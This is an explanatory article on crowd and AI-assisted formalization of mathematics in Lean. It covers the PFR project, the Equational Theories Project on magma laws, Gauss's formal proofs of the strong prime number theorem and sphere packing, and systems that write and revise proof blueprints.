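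The graph had to change to keep the list useful. Tao split a section called "First estimate" into six pieces so that beginners could take one. Four were special cases of earlier lemmas, and two combined those four. He found it strange to be racing to keep the blueprint, the list and the stubs up to date without writing any code. Provers also split nodes. Kyle Miller reduced one bound to a single identity and handed that back as a new task, which Mantas Baksys later completed.

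Many of the statements also needed repair. Tao warned that they often lacked basic hypotheses and made finding these part of the job. Floris van Doorn noticed that one lemma needed the assumption that 1 + 1 = 0, which the paper had also omitted. Someone had marked the definition of conditional independence as done when no valid definition existed, and several tasks had to wait until Tao supplied one.

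A missing proof delayed the work much less than a missing statement. Dillies and Bhavik Mehta had taken on a hard step, the entropic Balog–Szemerédi–Gowers lemma, but on 24 November they were still thinking about the proof and did not plan to write any Lean for six days. Tao asked them for just the statement, since another node depended on it. Three days later he wrote a provisional statement himself, and van Doorn proved the dependent node.

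### One node, from posting to proof

The first item on Tao's list of 21 November was "Bounded entropy implies concentration". The claim is that a random variable with finitely many values and entropy H takes some value with probability at least e⁻ᴴ. For a fair die, H is log 6, so the bound is 1/6, the probability of each face.

The proof takes a few lines on paper. The entropy H of X is the average of −log P(X = s) over the values s, weighted by their probabilities. The smallest of several numbers is never more than their average, so some s has −log P(X = s) ≤ H. This s has probability at least e⁻ᴴ.

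Bayer, who knew probability theory and had mostly used the proof assistant Isabelle, claimed the node the same day. According to Tao's *Outstanding tasks, version 3.0* (2023), two other people reported on 26 November that they had been working on the node by mistake. One, a hobbyist with the username llllvvuu, had seen the lemma on Twitter and tried it in order to learn Lean. The other, Paul Lezeau, had misread the list and believed he had a full proof. Bayer suggested using Lezeau's proof.

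Lezeau's code still had a `sorry` in place of a proof that −log x ≤ −x log x for x between 0 and 1. Sixteen minutes after he submitted it, Tao pointed out that the inequality goes the other way. At x = 1/2, the left side is about 0.69 and the right side about 0.35. Lezeau had in effect left the weights out of the average. He posted a corrected argument within the hour, and llllvvuu used some of his code to fill out the other version. One assumption about total probability remained. Rémy Degenne, who knew Mathlib's probability theory well, suggested adding the hypothesis that X is measurable. Twelve minutes later, on 27 November, llllvvuu reported that the proof compiled. Tao had posted the task six days earlier.

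The provers had to know what entropy is, how logarithms behave and, above all, how Mathlib handles measures, but they didn't need to know about subspaces, Ruzsa distance or τ. Nobody had to wait for them either. Sébastien Gouëzel needed this lemma to get from the entropy version of PFR back to sets, and he had essentially finished that step while the lemma was still unproved. Tao's correction to the inequality only saved time, since nobody could have proved the false version.

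Other contributors did need information from outside their node, and, as in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, one of the proof's authors, Tao, was there to answer. Rob Lewis was following the project "hyper locally" and did not know whether he could assume that some variables were measurable. Arend Mellendijk and Tao told him he could. In Tao's *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0* (2023), Ben Eltschig got stuck on an inequality that he thought the blueprint required. Tao replied that the proof did not need it and named the lemma to use instead.

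### The slow parts

Lean accepted the main theorem on 5 December, 22 days after the project opened. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) thanked nineteen people by name. Plus' *Proof assistants part 2* puts the group at about thirty, including computer scientists and people who simply enjoy puzzles. Tao estimated that he had written about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating everybody else.

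He found the most interesting mathematics fairly easy to formalize, while the "obvious" steps took longest, especially those about independent random variables. A mathematician can simply write "take three independent copies". Van Doorn found this painful in Lean, because the variables may be defined on three different probability spaces and an ordinary Lean vector holds objects of only one type. Kalle Kytölä stopped for the night at another "obvious" fact, that if four variables are independent, the sum of two of them is independent of the sum of the other two. Such conditions held up the last node in the main proof (*Outstanding tasks, version 5.0*, Tao, 2023). *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) recalls that the final result needed for PFR was that the sets {1}, {2} and {3,4} have no elements in common.

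Building the library was also a large part of the work, because Mathlib had no general theory of entropy and the volunteers had to write one. Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines, and thought that all of them dealt with notions the paper recalls in its appendix rather than with its main part.

The theorem was easy to state and needed only one definition that was not already in Mathlib, but infinite sets caused a problem. The Lean function that counts a set's elements returns 0 for an infinite set. Gouëzel noticed that the theorem therefore held for infinite groups "for stupid reasons", because one could cover A with infinitely many copies of {0} and the count would be 0. Tao drafted a version meant to handle infinite groups properly, but Massot saw that the same convention again allowed A to be infinite, so he wrote a correct statement and proved it.

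### Why this proof divided easily

The paper was 28 pages long and almost self-contained. It relied on Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages, and on one fairly easy lemma from an earlier paper of Tao's. Tao (2023) wrote that the proof was short and elementary enough for him to draft the blueprint in advance, largely from the paper. He thought a larger project would need a group to write the blueprint while others wrote the code. He and his co-authors had just gone over the paper several times, and the volunteers found only very minor errors in it. Van Doorn was impressed that the blueprint was detailed enough for a Lean expert to write the formal proofs quite easily.

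The subject helped too. Buzzard said that a new paper in combinatorics may be fairly close to the axioms, whereas one in number theory may depend on thousands of pages of earlier work. Posting as xenaproject (2023), he said that even *stating* the main theorems of recent papers by two of his colleagues would be an extremely long project.

Massot added a social reason, which is that a Peter Scholze or a Terence Tao can announce a project and have fifteen people working on it at once, but most mathematicians can't. A project on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem finished in the same week, but it had progressed much more slowly and attracted no such rush of volunteers. He also noted that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online during the three weeks. PFR is probably close to the best case for this way of working, so its speed is a poor guide to what an ordinary proof would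 need.

### From 12 to 11 to 9

The day after the proof was complete, Tao mentioned that a commenter on his blog had found a way to lower the exponent from 12 to 11. When K doubles, the limit 2K¹² grows by a factor of 4,096, and 2K¹¹ by a factor of 2,048. Tao (2024), in *Marton's Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture*, credits the improvement to Jyun-Jie Liao, who modified the original method. Tao expected such an extension to take days if people stayed as active as before, though both the blueprint and the code would need work. The volunteers formalized Liao's argument in a second stage of the project, according to *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, an entry in Reservoir, Lean's package directory.

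The structure of the graph makes this kind of revision easy. Sharper estimates for lowering τ leave the basic facts about entropy unchanged, along with the proof that some pair has the lowest score. The passage from entropy back to sets needs only a new constant. On paper, somebody would have to reread the argument to find every place where the old constant mattered, whereas Lean flags the proofs that break.

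Proving new consequences also took little effort. On 29 November Thomas Bloom asked for a form of PFR that computer scientists use, and Tao planned it as three lemmas the same day. Adam Topaz proved the first within hours, llllvvuu the second on 2 December, and Mellendijk the third on 3 December. Bloom then wrote his own plan for a consequence about the integers, which he announced in *Weak PFR over the integers* (Bloom, 2023). Its proof needed a more general definition of entropy, because the integers are infinite. Tao (2023) reported in *Outstanding tasks, version 8.0* that the existing code had been adapted to such a definition by 17 December.

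The next improvement took much longer to formalize. Tao (2024), in *New PFR papers*, announced in April that Liao had lowered the exponent again, from 11 to 9, and that they would try to formalize the result. In May, Tao (2024), in *New PFR bounds, outstanding tasks V1*, opened a third phase with 46 new nodes for an extension to other groups, and promised a similar plan for the exponent. The work had to restart in November, when Tao (2024), in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0*, counted about 46 nodes still to fill in. The exponent reached 9 in Lean only around May 2025, more than a year after Liao's paper, and Tao (2025), in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0*, credited the "heroic efforts" of one person, Gouëzel. The extension to other groups was then about half done, with 18 `sorry`s left. The volunteers could build on the old graph, but the new arguments needed new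 nodes, and there was no longer a crowd working to prove them.

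## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million small questions

The volunteers of the Liquid Tensor Experiment and the PFR project formalized proofs that mathematicians had already found. In September 2024 Terence Tao opened a project to answer 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions about simple algebraic equations. Most of the questions had no known answer. By 14 April 2025, more than fifty people had answered all of them, with proofs in Lean. The problem already consisted of separate questions, so nobody had to divide a long argument into nodes.

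### Magmas and laws

A magma is a set with an operation ∘ that turns any two elements, in order, into an element of the set. The integers with subtraction are an example. A magma satisfies an equational law, such as the commutative law x∘y = y∘x, if the equation holds whatever elements its variables stand for. The integers satisfy the commutative law with addition but not with subtraction. Law A implies law B if every magma that satisfies A also satisfies B.

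For example, x = x∘y implies x = x∘x, because an equation that holds for every y also holds when y is x. But x = x∘x does not imply x∘y = y∘x. One counterexample uses the elements 0 and 1 with the rule x∘y = x, so the operation always returns its left input. Then 0∘0 = 0 and 1∘1 = 1, as x = x∘x requires, but 0∘1 = 0 and 1∘0 = 1, so x∘y = y∘x fails.

An implication can therefore be proved with a derivation or refuted with a single magma, and Lean can check either. Finding the derivation or magma can be much harder than checking it. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind, and some refutations need an infinite magma.

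The project covered laws that use ∘ at most four times. There are 4,694 of them, if we ignore the names of the variables and which side of the equation comes first. Asking whether each law implies each of the others gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. The contributors numbered the laws. For example, x = x∘x is law 3 and the commutative law is law 43.

### How one proof answers many questions

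If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so nobody has to prove that separately. One refutation can also give another. If A implies B but not C, then B does not imply C, since otherwise A would imply C.

Duality roughly halves the number of questions left to settle. Swapping the two inputs of every operation turns x = x∘y into x = y∘x and leaves x = x∘x unchanged. A proof still works when the inputs are swapped throughout, so the proof that x = x∘y implies x = x∘x also shows that x = y∘x implies x = x∘x.

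A single magma can also refute many implications at once. One file in the project gives a six-element table that satisfies two listed laws and breaks 23 others, refuting 46 implications.

Bolan and colleagues report that the project formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, less than 3% of the total, and that everything else followed from these. About 8.2 million of the possible implications are true, and about 7 million of those are true because 1,496 of the laws hold only in a magma with one element. For instance, x = y∘z says that every x equals the same thing, so all elements are equal. A one-element magma satisfies every law, so each of these 1,496 laws implies all 4,694. It isn't always obvious that a law belongs to this group. Before the project, every known proof that x = (y∘x)∘((x∘z)∘z) does had come from a computer.

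Programs outside Lean work out the millions of answers that follow by transitivity and duality. The contributors could have proved this step in Lean but didn't, so anyone relying on the whole table has to trust those programs as well as Lean's kernel.

### From 22 million to none

The idea came from a July 2023 question on the website MathOverflow about two algebraic laws. Tao and Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, answered a follow-up question with a small graph of implications. Tao suggested on social media that somebody extend it, but nobody volunteered. After PFR, he wanted to find out whether a crowd could produce new theorems as well as formalize old ones, and he announced the project on his blog on 25 September 2024.

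In *Thoughts and impressions thread* (2024), a running log of the project's first days, Tao called the pace "insane" even compared with PFR. On the second day Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, used a program to write 19,000 proofs, and a little over an hour later he had 54,000. Each proof was one line long and only substituted variables, as in the proof that x = x∘y implies x = x∘x. Simple rewriting of this kind produced about 15,000 implications directly, and about four million more followed by transitivity.

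Brute force worked even better for refutations. A program tried all of the about 4.3 billion operations on sets of two to four elements and recorded which laws each one satisfied. This took 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of these magmas were enough to refute 13,632,566 implications, or 62% of those the project had to decide. But there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations on a set of five elements, far too many to try.

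For larger magmas, contributors searched families defined by a simple formula, such as x∘y = ax + by modulo a prime. Law 1286, x = y∘(((x∘y)∘x)∘y), shows why this was necessary. Its smallest finite example with more than one element has seven, so the search up to size four could not find it. The formula x∘y = x + 7y modulo 11 also satisfies law 1286, but it gives 1∘1 = 8, which violates law 3, x = x∘x. Law 1286 therefore does not imply law 3.

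Automated theorem provers handled the true implications. These programs search for a proof by combining equations and, unlike language models, follow fixed rules of logic. In an example from *Equational Theories Project*, slides by two contributors (Weber and Tsyrklevich, 2025), a prover called Vampire shows that x = x∘((x∘x)∘y) implies x = x∘(x∘x). The proof applies the law inside itself. Let u = x∘x and y = (u∘u)∘z. Then (x∘x)∘y is u∘((u∘u)∘z), which is the right-hand side of the law with u in place of x. It therefore equals u, and the law becomes x = x∘u. By 4 October, nine days after the launch, all the true implications had formal proofs.

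The remaining implications were false, but nobody had yet refuted them. In slides from 2025, Bolan and colleagues say that the easy methods together left about a thousand questions open. Tao (2024) gave a count in *713, 1289, 1447* shortly before the last answers came in. The table combines his figures with those from the log, the January slides and the final report.

| Date | Days since launch | Questions without an answer | Answers without a Lean proof |
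|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 0 | 22,028,942 | |
| 30 September | 5 | about 3 million, treating equivalent laws as one | |
| 16 October | 21 | 362 | |
| 10 November | 46 | 2, counting dual pairs once | 61, with 125 more that follow from them |
| 21 November | 57 | 0 | |
| 14 January 2025 | 111 | 0 | 3 |
| 14 April 2025 | 201 | 0 | 0 |

A notice from the University of Cambridge (2024) for a talk on 31 October described the project as 99.9991% complete, but finishing it took more than five more months. Perhaps two dozen refutations needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest showed that law 1729, x = (y∘y)∘((y∘x)∘y), does not imply law 817, x = x∘((x∘x)∘(x∘x)). It took months to find and formalize, and several people wrote just over 4,000 lines of Lean for it. The project's size is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. After the last answer arrived, the formalization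 took more than twice as long as the whole search had.

### Building an infinite magma one entry at a time

Once the easy questions were gone, contributors could see which hard ones were typical. One asked whether law 65, which they named "Asterix", implies law 1491, "Obelix":

- Asterix: x = y∘(x∘(y∘x))
- Obelix: x = (y∘x)∘(y∘(y∘x))

In a finite magma, Asterix implies Obelix. Under Asterix, every x equals y combined with some element, so combining y with all the elements produces every element. Because the magma is finite, no element is produced twice, so y∘a = y∘b only if a = b. Replacing x with y∘x in Asterix gives y∘x = y∘((y∘x)∘(y∘(y∘x))), and cancelling the first y on each side leaves Obelix.

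The cancelling step can fail in an infinite magma. To show that Asterix does not imply Obelix in general, the contributors developed what they called the greedy method, which builds an infinite magma by filling in its table one entry at a time. Bolan and colleagues present the method as the group's work and trace such constructions back to the logician Thoralf Skolem.

Their worked example is shorter than Asterix. It shows that law 73, x = y∘(y∘(x∘y)), does not imply law 4380, x∘(x∘x) = (x∘x)∘x. The elements are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the table starts with only four entries:

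0∘0 = 1, 0∘1 = 2, 0∘2 = 0, 1∘0 = 3.

These already break law 4380, because 0∘(0∘0) is 0∘1, which is 2, while (0∘0)∘0 is 1∘0, which is 3. The rest of the table has to be filled so that law 73 holds everywhere, without changing any entry. Three rules make sure that this never becomes impossible:

1. If y∘(x∘y) has a value, then y∘(y∘(x∘y)) has the value x.
2. If x∘y and z∘y have the same value, then x = z.
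3. The value of x∘y is never y.

Rule 1 requires law 73 to hold for the entries filled so far, but it isn't enough by itself. If x∘y and z∘y both equaled w for two different numbers x and z, rule 1 would eventually require y∘(y∘w) to equal both x and z. Rule 2 prevents that. Law 73 does not require rule 3, but rule 3 removes some awkward cases.

Suppose the next empty entry is 0∘3. We give it a number that has not appeared yet, 4. Since 3 is 1∘0, this entry is 0∘(1∘0), and rule 1 requires 0∘(0∘(1∘0)), which is now 0∘4, to be 1. So we also set 0∘4 = 1. For the entry 1∘1, we choose another new number, 5, and we don't have to fill in anything else, because no entry of the form d∘1 has the value 1.

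The general step is the same. To fill in a∘b, we choose a new number c and set a∘b = c. If b is d∘a for some d, we also set a∘c = d. Rule 2 allows at most one such d. New numbers cannot clash with old entries, so the three rules still hold after every step. If we go through all pairs of whole numbers in a fixed order, each entry eventually gets a value, and the completed table satisfies law 73 but breaks law 4380. It is enough to prove that the step always works and have Lean check the proof, so nobody has to write down the infinite table.

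The method answered hundreds of other questions, partly because much of it could be automated. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thread on 11 October, Tao suggested automating the remaining cases, except any that volunteers wanted to do for practice. Weber and Tsyrklevich describe a program that finds the rules. It starts with the law alone and uses Vampire to try to prove that the rules still hold after each step. If they don't, it uses Vampire to search for a small table where the step fails, then adds a rule to exclude it. For law 1648, x = (x∘y)∘((x∘y)∘y), the first rule found this way had six conditions and was far too specific. The program then removed unneeded conditions and generalized the others, which produced rule 2 above.

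Rules that a law does not require, like rule 3, were harder to automate. The contributors could not get a program to guess the "inspired" ones, although a prover could test a guess. A guess was useless if, together with the existing rules, it implied the law they were trying to break. If the prover failed to find such an implication, the rule was probably safe. People supplied the construction and some of the rules, and programs applied the construction to cases too tedious to work through by hand.

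### Mistakes in the written arguments

The greedy step looks easy in the example, but more rules create more cases, and people kept missing some. Bolan and colleagues call human checking of these arguments highly error-prone. Provers and the Lean formalization often exposed important gaps, and some of the rule sets needed major revision. In a master's thesis on the project, Petracci describes one such case, the proof that law 1516, x = (y∘y)∘(x∘(x∘y)), does not imply law 255, x = ((x∘x)∘x)∘x. This implication was one of the last two open questions on 10 November, and formalizing the proof in Lean revealed errors in the written version.

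In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Lean mostly confirmed a carefully written proof. In the Equational Theories Project, the arguments were new and came quickly from people who often did not know each other. An incorrect refutation would also have affected the other answers derived from it by transitivity.

Computer output could also be wrong, so the contributors had each prover write out its steps, then used their own scripts to turn those steps into a Lean proof for the kernel to check. This was sometimes difficult. On 10 November Tao singled out eight refutations that rested on large greedy constructions checked only by a program called a SAT solver. The rules for such constructions could be hard to formalize efficiently, and people sometimes replaced them with shorter sets of their own.

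### Who did the work

The final report has 34 authors. Most are academics, from master's students to professors, and a few work in companies. Seven list no affiliation, though they aren't necessarily all amateurs. Some of the most useful early work came from people who were new to the subject or to Lean.

Amir Livne Bar-on, who has a background in software, saw Tao's blog post a few hours after it appeared. He was surprised that nobody had written a program to list the laws, so he wrote one. He also wrote rough scripts for analysing the graph, hoping that better-qualified people would replace them. He thought this brought the analysis in Lean forward a little but did not affect the other automation. Vlad Tsyrklevich joined in the first two days, and his brute-force search was slow because he was just learning to build a Lean project. In January he presented the project's results with Daniel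 Weber of Ben-Gurion University.

The resistant laws went more often to professional mathematicians. According to a list of them in the Zulip Chat Archive, Nielsen analysed laws 1722, 1518 and 3308 and one of the implications from law 1516. Tao analysed law 3342, and Weber formalized the result. It was common for one person to find the argument and another to write the Lean proof.

Language models did little of the mathematics. In the first week Tao expected AI tools to start contributing soon, and early on people hoped that language models would generate many of the proofs. Contributors instead used them to write code for the websites and to complete lines of Lean. Tao also found GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, useful for translating between Lean and the LaTeX of the blueprint. ChatGPT made one real mathematical contribution by guessing a complete set of rewriting rules for the law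 x∘y = x∘((y∘y)∘z). Once checked, the rules settled every implication from that law. On the difficult questions, the models produced no useful ideas that the participants could not already propose.

That was true of the public models of 2024 and early 2025. By March 2026, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on Tao's blog, listed frontier AI systems as one way to settle many of these questions. Small, cheap models still did no better than chance, and a page of advice raised their score only to between 55% and 60%. Tao and Damek Davis launched a contest to write the best such page of at most 10 kilobytes.

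A simpler kind of AI predicted the answers well. The contributors trained a small neural network on 60% of the graph, and it correctly answered 99.7% of the questions in a part it had not seen. When trained on just 0.1%, it correctly answered 92.2%. But its answers come without reasons, and an error rate of 0.3% over the whole graph would mean about 66,000 wrong answers. The network is also a poor summary of the graph, because it takes up 700 kilobytes when compressed, while the complete table of answers takes up 40.

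### What the organizers learned

Most proofs did not exist yet, so the blueprint could not guide this project as it had guided PFR. Bolan and colleagues instead used it to record methods and plan individual hard cases. The blueprint for the refutation from law 1729, for example, went through several revisions alongside the Lean code. For the project as a whole, they replaced the dependency graph with a website that counted the open questions and let people explore the answers so far.

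To make this work, the contributors had to track which answers were believed but not yet proved. On the second day, Bhavik Mehta pointed out that a missing arrow in the hand-drawn diagram of implications could mean either that the implication was false or that nobody had looked at it. The contributors later marked each question as unknown, conjectured or proved, where "conjectured" meant that somebody had an argument but no Lean proof. Others could then build on an answer before it was formalized, and those who liked formalizing could see which arguments they could work on. The label is more useful than a `sorry`, which looks the same whether someone has a full written proof or only hopes the statement is true.

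Discussion began on Zulip, with a separate thread for each topic, and moved to GitHub when there was a task to do. Tao at first recorded by hand who was working on what, as he had in the PFR project, but this soon became "extraordinarily time-consuming". Pietro Monticone and Shreyas Srinivas set up a board where people claimed tasks themselves, and a script made sure that no task had two owners. The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the system. On 1 October, Tao also proposed separate teams that would pass work along, beginning with one that picked out interesting questions (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). The next day he thought the project might still be too small for that.

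Srinivas noticed on the second day that quick people took most tasks before anyone slower could start, so the format favoured a competitive mindset. Tao hoped that harder tasks would suit people who preferred to think for longer, and the project's last months did consist mostly of harder ones.

Every contribution had to compile and pass two further checks. One tool replayed the proofs through Lean's kernel, and a separately written program, lean4lean, checked them again. The project also banned `native_decide`, a command that makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. These checks don't catch a badly chosen definition or a script that reads the wrong column of a table, and Bolan and colleagues stress that people remain responsible for both. They would appoint more maintainers before launch next time. Because there were too few reviewers at the start, the team wrote its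 own theory of free magmas before realizing that Mathlib already had one, and by then it did not seem worth changing.

Tao chose the problem partly because it suited a crowd. The questions were independent, elementary and easy to check, and every answer visibly changed the count. The project also needed no equivalent of the entropy library that had delayed the start of PFR. Bolan and colleagues say in their slides that they chose a maximally favourable case, and they expect that in a less elementary subject, formalizing each small contribution could become the bottleneck. The project is good evidence that a crowd can do original mathematics when the problem comes in pieces, but much weaker evidence that other research problems can be put in that form.

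### The question that is left

During the project, contributors began a second graph, which records whether A implies B in every finite magma. The two graphs are almost the same, but at least 820 implications hold for finite magmas and not for all magmas, such as the one between the Asterix and Obelix equations. On 23 October, Weber suggested that Vampire could look for more of these if it could assume the fact behind that example, that a map from a finite set to itself reaches every element exactly when it never repeats a value (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). This produced about 200 new implications.

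Nobody in the project could decide whether law 677, x = y∘(x∘((y∘x)∘y)), implies law 255, x = ((x∘x)∘x)∘x, in every finite magma. This is the only gap in the finite graph, apart from its dual. The greedy method gives an infinite magma that satisfies 677 and breaks 255, but it cannot give a finite one. Formulas like ax + by do not help either. When Tao opened a thread on the problem in December 2024, he wrote that the participants knew "remarkably little" about the equation (Tao 2024, *FINITE*).

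For a while it looked as if a prover had found the answer. Contributors had given Prover9, another automated prover, the fact about finite sets as a premise, but with mistakes in how they wrote it. The intended premise is that two properties of the whole operation go together:

- for all x, y and z, if y∘x = z∘x then y = z;
- for all u and v, there is a w with w∘u = v.

If the writer leaves out the words "for all", Prover9 applies them to the entire premise. The premise then means that, for each separate choice of x, y, z, u and v, the two lines are either both true or both false. When y and z are the same element, the upper line is automatically true, so the lower one must also be true for every u and v, and in many finite magmas it is not. Mistakes of this kind led to several false proofs that 677 implies 255, in which the deductions were valid but the premise was not the one intended.

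The problem was still open in December 2025, when Bolan and colleagues put it first on their list of questions for future work. They suspect that some finite magma refutes the implication. The project's chapter on the problem, *Equation 677*, collects partial results and also leaves the problem open.

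## The prime number theorem and sphere packing: AI fills in and then writes the plan

In September 2025, a start-up called Math, Inc. announced that its AI system, Gauss, had formalized the strong prime number theorem before a volunteer project with the same goal had finished. In February 2026, Gauss completed a second volunteer project, on packing spheres in eight dimensions. People had written the blueprints for both proofs. Several research groups have since built systems that write the blueprint too, and others have asked whether a strong model needs one.

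### The strong prime number theorem

According to the prime number theorem, the number of primes up to x is roughly x/log x, and their ratio approaches 1 as x grows. A formula called the logarithmic integral is more accurate. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. The first formula gives about 48.3 million, and the logarithmic integral gives 50,849,235. The strong form of the theorem limits the error in this second estimate.

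Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao started a Lean project on the prime number theorem in January 2024. The volunteers already had a version with a weaker limit on the error when Math, Inc. announced the strong form on 11 September 2025. Auguste Poiroux (2025), one of Gauss's developers, explained in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* who had done what. Gauss wrote four files of supporting theory, from complex analysis to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Three more files, including the one named after the theorem, came from the volunteers' code. Math, Inc. changed a few statements in them to get the stronger limit, and Gauss repaired the proofs. People wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of its informal proofs.

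Gauss worked mostly from the leaves of the graph upwards. When it failed at a node, it analysed the failure, and people then revised the blueprint. Poiroux named three possible causes: the Lean statement mistranslated the informal one, the step was too large, or the informal statement was false. When a step was too large, he called the mathematician's role "critical", because somebody had to add intermediate statements. One lemma about an antiderivative ended up with its own graph. Adam Topaz, who had helped lead the Liquid Tensor Experiment, remarked that most of the lemmas in the blueprint would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. The steps got larger closer to the final theorem, as Gauss improved during the project.

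Some mistranslated lemmas are easy to prove. Jason Rute, who follows AI theorem proving closely, gave the example of 1/2 < 1. By default, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0, so the lemma becomes 0 < 1, which is true but useless in a proof that needs the fraction. Poiroux said this had happened a few times. In later steps, Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemma and sometimes used it. More often, a mistranslated lemma could not be proved, and a person had to step in.

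The work took about three weeks, while the volunteers' project took about 18 months. Rute thought the comparison needed care because many of the volunteers had joined to learn Lean, and experts had formalized the prime number theorem faster. Gauss could also build on what the volunteers had produced. Kontorovich called it a great achievement with many caveats. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the commands that define new kinds of mathematical structure and found none, and Rute counted only about thirty definitions, all basic. Kim Morrison wanted to know whether Gauss could keep its code working as Lean and Mathlib changed, because one file already failed on a newer version. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project on Fermat's Last Theorem, said he would be "elated" if Math, Inc. finished first, but he was unsure how well such systems would handle definitions.

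### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight-dimensional space is to centre them on the points of a regular grid called the E₈ lattice. The spheres then fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Her proof uses a result by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which turns a question about all possible packings into a search for one function f. The function must meet three conditions:

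- f is not zero everywhere;
- f(x) is never positive when x is at distance 1 or more from the origin;
- its Fourier transform, f̂, is never negative.

No packing can then have a density above f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius 1/2. Viazovska found a function for which this upper bound is exactly π⁴/384. She built it from two other functions, a and b. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b.

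Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, began formalizing the proof in March 2024. They wrote a detailed blueprint and opened the project to volunteers in the summer of 2025. By the time Gauss took over, people had written about 20,000 lines of Lean, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). The code included the definitions of packing and density, the statement of the main theorem, the functions a and b, and much of the theory of modular forms behind them. They had not yet proved what the Fourier transform does to a and b. That proof requires moving a path of integration that touches the real line, where the functions inside the integral are undefined, and Mathlib had the necessary theorem only for rectangular paths.

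Gauss finished the proof in five days and brought the code to about 80,000 lines, which a later clean-up reduced to 60,000. According to an opinion piece in Live Science, the contributors had expected the remaining work to take months. Gauss supplied the missing argument about paths and also proved a general theorem on modular forms that the blueprint had mentioned but the main result did not need. Some of its proofs were hundreds of lines long, while others showed that 4 = 2 + 2 or repeated special cases of results already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues say generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up.

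The volunteers did not expect this. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) recounts that they had welcomed AI contributions, and that Math, Inc. had worked with them in November 2025 and then gone silent. Matthew Ballard, another Lean user, called the result a "drive-by proving". Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The participants had wanted to understand the argument better and to build a library that others could use. They feared that the company would declare the project finished and that nobody would then revise the code. Hariharan told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that the group had also set aside part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux told the magazine that the company had been too small to work on both the project and its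 AI, and that in the excitement it had not fully considered the consequences. Math, Inc. has since credited the team and agreed to help clean up the code.

Gauss next formalized the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. Poiroux said it received only the published paper this time, and it produced about 120,000 lines. Avigad notes that the result builds on the eight-dimensional one, so Gauss probably still benefited from the volunteers' definitions. But nobody had prepared a blueprint of the new argument. Math, Inc. has not released Gauss, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) complain in *LeanMarathon* that outsiders know nothing about how it and similar commercial systems work. Researchers have explained how several other systems write a plan.

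### Writing a blueprint and revising it after failures

Goedel-Architect, the system by Chung and colleagues, starts from a formal statement and repeats three steps.

1. **Write the blueprint.** A language model writes a Lean file in which every lemma has a formal statement, a list of the lemmas its proof may use, and a placeholder instead of a proof. The instructions ask for lemmas that need at most one or two new ideas each. A program rejects the file if it doesn't compile, has a cycle, contains a lemma that the main theorem doesn't need, or changes the main theorem.
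2. **Prove the lemmas in parallel.** Each lemma goes to a separate prover, which sees only that lemma and the statements on its list. The prover may return a proof or a proof that the lemma is false. Otherwise it returns a report on whether the statement looks wrong or the proof is too hard, with a suggested repair.
3. **Revise the blueprint.** Another call to the model reads these results and rewrites the graph. It can correct a statement, split a lemma or change what a lemma may use. Proofs already found remain in place as long as their statements and dependencies stay the same.

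One problem is to prove that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a non-negative integer. The first blueprint included the lemma that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) has the form f(n) = nᵏ. A prover disproved it with the function that is always 0, and the next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. A prover disproved at least one proposed lemma on 292 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition.

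In another problem, the lemma was true but too hard to prove in one go. It said that a polynomial beginning with x⁵ cannot have five different integer roots if at most two of its coefficients are nonzero. The prover ran out of budget, but its report suggested splitting the proof into cases:

- x⁵ has only the root 0.
- x⁵ + axᵏ, with k at least 2, has 0 as a repeated root.
- x⁵ + ax is x(x⁴ + a), which has at most three integer roots.
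- x⁵ + a has at most one integer root.

The next blueprint had a lemma for each case, and the provers then completed the whole problem. Mathematicians had made this kind of repair for Gauss.

Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model with downloadable weights, Goedel-Architect solved 200 of the 672 problems with its first blueprint and 508 (75.6%) after up to 16 revisions. The whole run cost $294, about 44 cents a problem. Each revision also gave the provers more attempts, so the increase can't be credited to better planning alone. Chung and colleagues also gave the same model Lean and a search tool but no blueprint. On 200 randomly chosen problems, it solved 54.5% with 32 attempts at each, while Goedel-Architect solved 76% in one run of eight revisions.

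They also tested Hilbert, an earlier system that keeps splitting goals into smaller ones without revising one overall graph. On an easier benchmark, Hilbert solved 83.6% of the problems with this model, while the same model with tools but no plan solved 97.1%. The comparison is uneven because the agent without a plan had 32 attempts to Hilbert's one, but splitting a problem clearly doesn't guarantee an advantage.

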